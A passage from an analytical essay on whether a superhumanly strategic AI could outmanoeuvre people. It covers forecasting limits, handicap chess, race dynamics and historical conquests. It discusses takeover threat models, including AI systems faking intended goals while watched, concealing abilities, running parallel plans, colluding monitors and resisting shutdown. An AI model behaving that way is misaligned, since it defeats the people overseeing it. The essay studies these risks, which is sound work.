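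The way people get these jobs could also explain these figures. Medical schools choose students largely by grades and exams, which measure much the same abilities as the army's test, so doctors would score highly even if their work needed less reasoning than running a company. The pressure and uncertainty may also put many able people off becoming chief executives, according to a Science Norway article on the Swedish data.

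Companies also look for many qualities at once. Suppose they appoint the most suitable person in every thousand. These people will be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average in suitability. If suitability has a correlation of r with the test, their average score will be

3.4 × r

An average score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean implies a correlation of 0.25. For chief executives to average three standard deviations above it, the correlation would have to be about 0.9, and hardly anything except the test score would matter. The Swedish figures are therefore what we would expect if reasoning were one useful quality among several.

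They also show that scores rose with responsibility. Men who ran companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the average, less than half the margin of those who ran the largest companies. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) combined test scores with height and a measure of non-cognitive ability. The typical head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent on this combined measure, and pay rose steadily with it. But the correlations were fairly low, and Adams and colleagues had estimated in a 2014 version that these traits explained less than a quarter of the extra pay chief executives receive.

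Barak and Edelman doubt that companies are missing a chance to hire cleverer leaders, because chief executives are paid so much that boards have a strong reason to choose well. But they also write that people disagree about how good a chief executive is even after seeing the results. If so, a board could overlook a valuable quality for a long time.

The argument may also be too strong, because if unpredictability made strategic ability nearly worthless, it would hardly matter who led a company or an army. Yet another of the essay's readers points out that some chief executives do consistently better than others. Barak replies that success depends on how well leaders fit their situation. Steve Jobs, for example, made Apple enormously successful but had failed with his previous company, NeXT. This is a good reason not to treat leadership as a single talent, but recognising what a situation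 requires is itself part of strategy. The Swedish data also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what a planner far outside it would achieve.

### Planning without long forecasts

A planner who can't see far ahead can still do well by checking the situation often. If each measurement has an error of e and errors double daily, someone who measures every morning never works with an error larger than 2e. Someone who measures weekly ends up with an error of 128e, and would need instruments 64 times as accurate to do as well. Unpredictability therefore favours whoever reacts fastest, which is worrying for governments that take months to change a policy. People can use machines to react faster too, but only where they are willing to let the machines act without waiting for approval.

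A planner can also make the future easier to predict by controlling it. Nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature three weeks from now, but a thermostat can keep a room close to 20 degrees without forecasting anything. Similarly, a company that can't predict what its customers will want may buy the only shop in town, and so control what they can choose from.

Where people can't control events, resources that are useful in many situations substitute for foresight. A family that doesn't know whether it will face illness, a flood or unemployment can still save money. In the comments on *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that for this reason chaos limits strategy less than Barak and Edelman suppose. In a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds, the effects of the starting position eventually disappear. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries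 without settling around an average, so an early lead in them may last.

Barak answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and that simple methods capture them about as well as complicated ones. This argument works for forecasting the size of an economy, but less well for the question of who will own it. Even if every firm knows that an industry will grow, the one that secures the best suppliers first can still gain the most.

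Sometimes a slightly better forecast is enough to gain an advantage over an opponent. In early June 1944 Allied meteorologists predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the invasion of Normandy went ahead on 6 June. German forecasters expected the bad weather to last, and Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. The Allies could forecast only a day or two further ahead than the Germans, which was enough for the invasion. They owed this advantage mainly to weather reports from the Atlantic that the Germans lacked, so by the counterfactual test, better reasoning would not have helped the Germans much.

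An opponent with no advantage in long-term planning could also choose short plans in fields where it is stronger, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman expect people's own AI systems to defend them there. The outcome then depends less on the limits of foresight and more on whether those systems are good enough and do what people want.

### How small edges add up

Even a small advantage can decide a long contest. A player who wins each round with a probability of 55 per cent has about a 63 per cent chance of winning most of 11 rounds. Over 101 rounds her chance is about 84 per cent, and over 1,001 it is more than 99.9 per cent. If p is her chance of winning a single round and n is the number of rounds, she can expect to finish ahead by roughly

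2(p − 0.5)√n

standard deviations, which is about 1 for 101 rounds. Four times as many rounds have the same effect as doubling her edge.

A small edge can also make up for fewer resources. Suppose two players each stake one coin per round until one of them has lost everything. If the better player starts with a coins and her opponent with b, her chance of winning is

(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ), where r = (1 − p) / p

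If the better player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round and starts with 5 coins against 15, she wins the contest 64 per cent of the time. If she starts with one coin against 19, she wins 19 per cent of the time. If the 5 and 15 coins are exchanged for 50 and 150 coins worth a tenth as much, she is almost certain to win, because a run of bad luck is now very unlikely to ruin her. The less skilled player should therefore try to settle the contest in a few large rounds.

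These results hold only if the rounds are independent and the loser keeps playing. If all 101 decisions rest on the same mistaken belief, they are closer to a single round. A government that loses a few small disputes may notice the pattern and change its methods or refuse to deal with that opponent again. If each round is a major decision that takes a year, 101 rounds would last about a century.

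### Chess with a piece missing

Handicap chess directly measures how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached and more than 3600 for the best engines. In an even game the engine wins so reliably that the result is a poor measure of how much its skill is worth. If the engine starts without a knight or a rook, one can find the handicap that makes the two sides equal.

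The best engine at this is a version of Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network. On 29 November 2025 it played strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem, most of whom started a rook ahead. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. The engine moved quickly and played up to a dozen games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in 31 games starting a rook down, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

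People do worse when they have less time. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes how Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost a match to the chess engine Leela although he started each game a rook ahead. In early 2026 Leela's operators offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat it over 30 games in which it gave up a queen in return for one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

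| What the engine gave up | Time for each player | Opponent | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
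| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

From such results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 who starts a rook ahead, or for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 who starts a knight ahead. When the engine starts without a rook, it performs about 600 rating points better in three-minute games than in slow ones, so more time to think helps people a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang drew four and lost six of his ten three-minute games a knight ahead, but won one and drew three of the other four games in his match.

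The engine wins these games partly by exploiting human errors. It would lose to perfect play whatever it did, so the objectively best move is often not the most useful one. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with giving up random play at rock-paper-scissors to exploit an opponent's habits. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says creating tension matters much more in such games than playing the best moves, even if the engine has to sacrifice another pawn or two. In Jerusalem, the engine kept positions complicated until people overlooked something. The five people who won simplified the position and scored at least 97 per cent on the website's measure of accuracy, while some who lost had scored 90 to 92 per cent.

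The players in Jerusalem scored 29 per cent against the engine when they had an extra rook, and players about 230 rating points stronger would be expected to score 50 per cent. With equal pieces, both groups would lose nearly every game, so the extra 230 points would make almost no difference.

### What games leave out

By the usual point values, a rook is worth only about an eighth of a side's pieces and pawns, so it is a smaller handicap than it sounds. An engine with a king and a few pawns would lose to any competent club player who had a full set. People might have thousands of times the resources of a newly hostile AI system, and handicap chess can't show whether better planning would overcome a gap that large.

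People at the board also can't call in allies, consult another engine, change the rules or refuse to play, all of which would help them in a real conflict. But they know exactly who their opponent is and what it wants, and they can practise. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against the engine, and had played many very fast games against a version that gave up a whole queen. A country facing a new kind of opponent might get only one attempt.

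Chess also has no dice or hidden cards, so calculating better helps more than it would in business or war. The results show that skill can be worth a substantial material advantage in a game that allows skill to affect the outcome. They don't show how much skill can affect outcomes in the world, which is what Barak and Edelman's critics dispute.

### The argument after 2025 and 2026

The near-tie between the best AI systems and professional forecasters in 2026 fits Barak and Edelman's first premise, because they would perform about equally if both were near the limit of how well anyone can forecast. But AI systems that were going to overtake people would also be level with them for a while. If the systems are well ahead of the professionals in a few years, that will show that the professionals were below the limit in 2026.

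The second premise has also held up fairly well, since AI systems have advanced fastest in work that a computer can check, and a simple program still beats them at running a simulated company. However, one of the reasons behind it now looks weaker. Barak and Edelman argued that machines would struggle to learn long tasks by trial and error, because a reward at the end teaches a system nothing if it never gets there. If each step avoids a dead end with probability q, the chance of completing H steps is

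q^H

A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. But if it already knows enough to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will succeed about nine times in ten and have plenty of successes to learn from. The rapid growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete suggests that starting with broad knowledge has made long tasks much easier to learn in this way.

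Work whose results come slowly remains hard for a machine to learn. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of self-driving cars have to wait for real journeys to reveal failures, and need people willing to take part before the faults are fixed. To learn company strategy, a machine would have to rely mostly on simulations and other people's experience.

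The comparison between people with AI helpers and an AI acting alone has become less reassuring. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone at chess, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since engines improved sharply around 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. The best model for ranking new ventures did worse when an investor's judgement was added. The human chief executive can still match the rival firm by following her AI advisers, but she then depends more on their loyalty than on her own judgement.

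Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, argues in recent comments that current models pursue the task they are given and have no lasting aims of their own, so one copy can be relied on to monitor another without the two colluding. He would worry more if models began to show the same long-term goals whatever job they were doing, or if developers replaced many separate agents with a single one that everyone talked to and that knew everything. He still regards the future beyond a few years as extremely uncertain.

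Neither author appears to have withdrawn the argument. Edelman may have been less committed to it from the start, since the version on the Alignment Forum says it fitted Barak's views more closely than his.

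## What an opponent would need besides human error

To outmanoeuvre people, an AI system would need more than the ability to predict their mistakes. It would need a goal that conflicts with theirs. It would also need access to something important, such as money, computer networks or weapons, and the resources to make use of it. Finally, it would need time to act before people noticed, and its tools would have to be better than the defenders'.

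Suppose that an opponent meets all these further conditions with probability c. It then beats people as they are with probability q, and would beat people with the same resources but no weaknesses with probability q₀. Curing the weaknesses lowers the chance of defeat by

c(q − q₀)

If c is 10 per cent, q is 60 per cent and q₀ is 20 per cent (invented figures), the chance of defeat falls from 6 to 2 per cent. Against an opponent so strong that q is 99 per cent and q₀ is 95 per cent, it falls only from 9.9 to 9.5 per cent, and people would gain far more by reducing c. Mistakes can also raise c, for example when a company gives a system access to its bank accounts because the system has behaved well so far.

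### A conflicting goal

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote their 2012 paper at the group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that AI systems far more capable than people would very likely have goals that conflict with ours. To finish a long task, a system has to keep working towards a result despite unexpected obstacles, so companies that want such work done will build systems that pursue goals. However, training rewards behaviour and may not produce the goal the developers intended. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because it led them to nourishing food, but they now satisfy it with junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so even a system with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to resist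 people.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that useful systems must pursue their goals by every possible means. A program that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good manager without considering how to control its customers' brains. Buyers may prefer such programs, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

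Grace also asks how far an AI system's values would differ from people's. A program that has learned from many photographs almost never draws a face without a nose, though a child drawing from memory might. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors may be no larger than the differences between people's values.

Bensinger and colleagues object that a system can give the right answers in an ethics test without sharing the values behind them. Grace partly agrees, accepting that a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended goal, and that its real goal could then be almost anything. A system that had the intended goal and one that was pretending would both behave well while people were watching, so good behaviour alone can't settle the disagreement.

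### Beating people who make no mistakes

Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. They expect the nation to win through better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. Even an eleventh-century general who made no mistakes would lose to tanks, so human error would explain almost none of such a defeat.

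Faster thinking does not speed up invention by the same amount, because experiments take time. Suppose a new device takes people ten months of thinking and two months of testing. Someone who thinks 10,000 times as fast would still need the two months for testing, and so would finish about six times as fast. Bensinger and colleagues accept this limit, but they expect a system that thinks this fast to work as the designers of space probes do, with careful planning, simulations and few real tests. If that cut the testing to two weeks, the system would be about 24 times as fast as people, enough for a very large lead within a few years.

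They also expect the system to conceal its abilities and prepare several plans at once, since only one has to work. If each of ten independent plans has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

But if each plan also has a 20 per cent chance of alerting people, the chance that at least one does is also 89 per cent. Having many plans helps most if the opponent can carry them out together, or if people don't recognise the failed ones as attacks.

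Computer security offers an example of technical skill that doesn't depend on human psychology. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without help. The models didn't have to deceive anyone or divide any allies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's cyber security agency advised organisations to reassess their resilience. Programmers' mistakes presumably caused some of the flaws, but even with better planning and cooperation, people could have removed only the flaws they were able to find in time.

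The test was easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier model, but neither solved any in the most difficult group.

Defenders can use similar models to find flaws before an attacker does. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best ones, and the gap later narrowed. Most defenders could therefore have tools nearly as good as a leading company's, but so could most attackers. Equal tools also help defenders less if they are slow to fix flaws. A hospital that takes a year to replace old software gains little from hearing about a flaw six months earlier.

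### How much warning people would have

In the online discussion of *The Problem*, several readers objected that it relies on AI moving very quickly from human ability to far beyond it. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to get from ordinary human play to beating the world champion. One reader thought three years with systems of roughly human ability would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

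A defender of the essay answered that people might not learn what they needed to know in this time, just as someone who has raised a baby dragon still doesn't know how it will behave once it can burn down the city. A critic replied that a change of conditions often makes no difference, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia. The critic's comparison works for ordinary faults, but it fails if the system is behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise, because its good behaviour then depends on the conditions that are about to change.

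### Intelligence and power

A prisoner can be much cleverer than his guards and still be unable to leave his cell. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have hardly changed biologically since prehistoric times, but knowledge and tools have made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to become ever more capable, but think people can prevent those capabilities from turning into dangerous power.

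Engineers can already give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. Suppose a company lets a program pay invoices, but the company's bank refuses to send more than €20,000 a day without a director's signature. Even if the clerks were careless and planned badly, a dishonest program that fooled all of them could steal only €20,000 before the next morning's audit.

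Redundancy also protects people who make mistakes. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together only one time in 1,000. But an intelligent opponent will look for a fault that all three share, and the chance of all three failing may then be closer to one in ten. An opponent's plans can also go wrong for reasons nobody could have predicted, as Barak and Edelman stress, but people can't rely on this when the plan is short.

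Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The near-tie between AI systems and professional forecasters in 2026 fits the first prediction. In an experiment, AI assistants steered people towards harmful choices, but the choices were imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor say that tests in which people have little to lose don't show whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous.

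They expect competition to discourage companies from giving up too much control, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo has overtaken the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence and closed. This is good evidence about faults that appear early, but a system that behaved well until it could win would look like the safest product on the market.

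Grace argues that people became powerful by cooperating and building on what earlier generations had learned, so a machine cleverer than any one person may still be much weaker than a society. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor if AI systems have to start with nothing, but it is less reassuring if people give them society's knowledge, tools and contacts.

### A theorem about reading the opponent's plans

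The economist Mehmet Ismail has proved that, under three assumptions, superhuman AI cannot exist. In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022), a superhuman system is one that beats a person at at least one game, never loses to that person at any game, and never plays worse than the average human. The assumptions are that the person can read the system's code and so knows its strategy, that she always chooses the best reply to it, and that the system can't copy her brain to predict what she will do.

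The proof uses a long centipede game, in which people usually pass at first and earn more by letting the pot grow. A system that almost always took the pot immediately would do worse than ordinary people. In a ten-move game, for example, a system that did so more than three quarters of the time would average less than 4.5 points, and Ismail treats anything under 5 as below average. To be superhuman, the system must therefore pass fairly often. But a person who has read its code knows when it is likely to stop, so she can take the pot just before then and earn more than it does. The system then loses at a game, so it is not superhuman.

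This result depends mostly on its definition and assumptions. A system that loses at the centipede game could still win a war. Nobody can work out what a large neural network will do just by reading its code, and running a copy to find out might need as much computing power as the original. The result also assumes that the person always finds the best reply, which rules out human error. Ismail accepts that a superhuman system might exist if any of the three assumptions failed.

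An opponent may not need to copy a human brain to steer people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a rough imitation of how some people had behaved, and it then steered others. The theorem is still useful because it shows that defenders gain a great deal if they can inspect an opponent's plans. Ismail recommends wide access to AI research for this reason, but that access also helps people who want to build something dangerous.

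### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known evidence that a small force can defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor, Atahualpa.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that horses, steel and guns do not fully explain these men's victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had more relevant experience than the rulers they met, who had never faced such invaders. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and both men were good at judging whom to befriend and when they could break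 a promise.

Local divisions mattered at least as much. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Historians such as Matthew Restall therefore object to giving a few Spaniards most of the credit. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, used Cortés for their own ends as much as he used them. Spain later broke its treaties with its allies and took control of the whole region.

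Other historians put more weight on disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven Cortés out of the city. An epidemic probably also killed Atahualpa's father. When Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother in the civil war that followed their father's death. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease destroyed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, an invader who seemed to beat an enemy 10,000 times as strong still beat one 1,000 times as strong. But an empire's strength may fall much faster than its population if an epidemic kills its commanders and starts a civil war.

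Kokotajlo's third case avoids this problem. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease, although holding a port is much easier than ruling an empire. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading more history has not changed his overall opinion. But the famous victories are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida to conquer it, and only four survived.

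Better judgement would have saved Atahualpa from capture, but it might only have delayed the Incas' defeat. He came to meet Pizarro with thousands of followers who carried few weapons, and a more suspicious emperor could probably have destroyed the Spanish force. The empire would still have faced new epidemics, bitter internal divisions and more Spanish expeditions. In 1536 the Incas, who by then knew their enemy well, besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards, along with their native allies, in Cusco for months but failed to retake the city.

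Unlike the Incas, people today can study AI systems for years before any of them becomes a serious opponent, and can use other AI systems to defend themselves. An AI system could also gain power without fighting people as a separate side. Kokotajlo suggests that one human group might defeat another with the help of AI advisers, which would gradually become the real rulers.

### Racing to build the opponent

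People could also lose control without any opponent planning it, if competition leads them to build systems they can't control. Suppose two firms can each either test a new system for a year or release it immediately. Leading the market is worth 60 to a firm and coming second is worth 20, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading. Each untested release adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both firms 100. The table shows a firm's average result:

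| | The other firm tests | The other firm doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | 40 | 10 |
| This firm doesn't test | 50 | 20 |

The firms face a social dilemma because each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both tested. If a disaster cost each firm 300 instead of 100, each would do better by testing, whatever the other did. Whether firms race therefore depends partly on how bad they think a disaster would be. A firm may also race because it thinks its rival would make worse use of the technology.

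*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes AI companies as being in such a race. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the winner to have only a small lead and don't expect it to slow down alone for safety. If the race continues, they expect people to lose effective control as the systems become superintelligent. Their best guess is that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger but think they would use the power more responsibly than their rivals. These are informed judgements about companies whose motives the authors can't observe directly.

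States have similar reasons to compete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that if AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much computing it could run. AI might also give one country decisive weapons. *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so that each can see what the other is doing.

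Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about companies, because regulation has ended many earlier races to cut corners on safety. Steamboat owners and meatpackers, for example, took fewer risks once the law made them bear more of the cost. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and no regulator has authority over both the United States and China.

A different argument is that the winner of the race would soon lose what it had won. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises a paper in which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that AI systems will increasingly absorb people's power instead of adding to it. If he is right, leading the market in the example would be worth no more than coming second, and neither firm would have a reason to skip the tests. Competitors who accepted this argument could stop racing without trusting one another, but those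 who rejected it would still have a reason to continue.

### Handing over decisions

People may also give up control because AI systems make good decisions. In November 2026 this became a public dispute between the leading AI developers. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and often should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a handover of society or a loss of human control.

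Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei believes AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three men lead competing businesses, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do under pressure.

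Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work. In practice, giving machines more work can lead to them governing people. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026 and speeds up the development of its successor. Amodei said that AI's ability to improve itself might need limits.

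Mowshowitz notes that people who are formally in charge but can't use their control have lost it. Suppose a manager can check 400 decisions a day, and an AI system makes 10,000. She must either approve 96 per cent of them unread or slow her company down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who has to approve every action usually either approves them without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor.

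People who freely choose to delegate decisions to an AI system have not been outmanoeuvred, and the choice can be sensible when the system decides better than they would and they can still take the decisions back. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply and saves money every year by employing fewer engineers. After ten years, nobody in the town knows how to run the pumps by hand. The town could have kept that ability by paying a few engineers to run them for one week a year, but if voters compare their water bills with the next town's, the council will be tempted to cut that week first.
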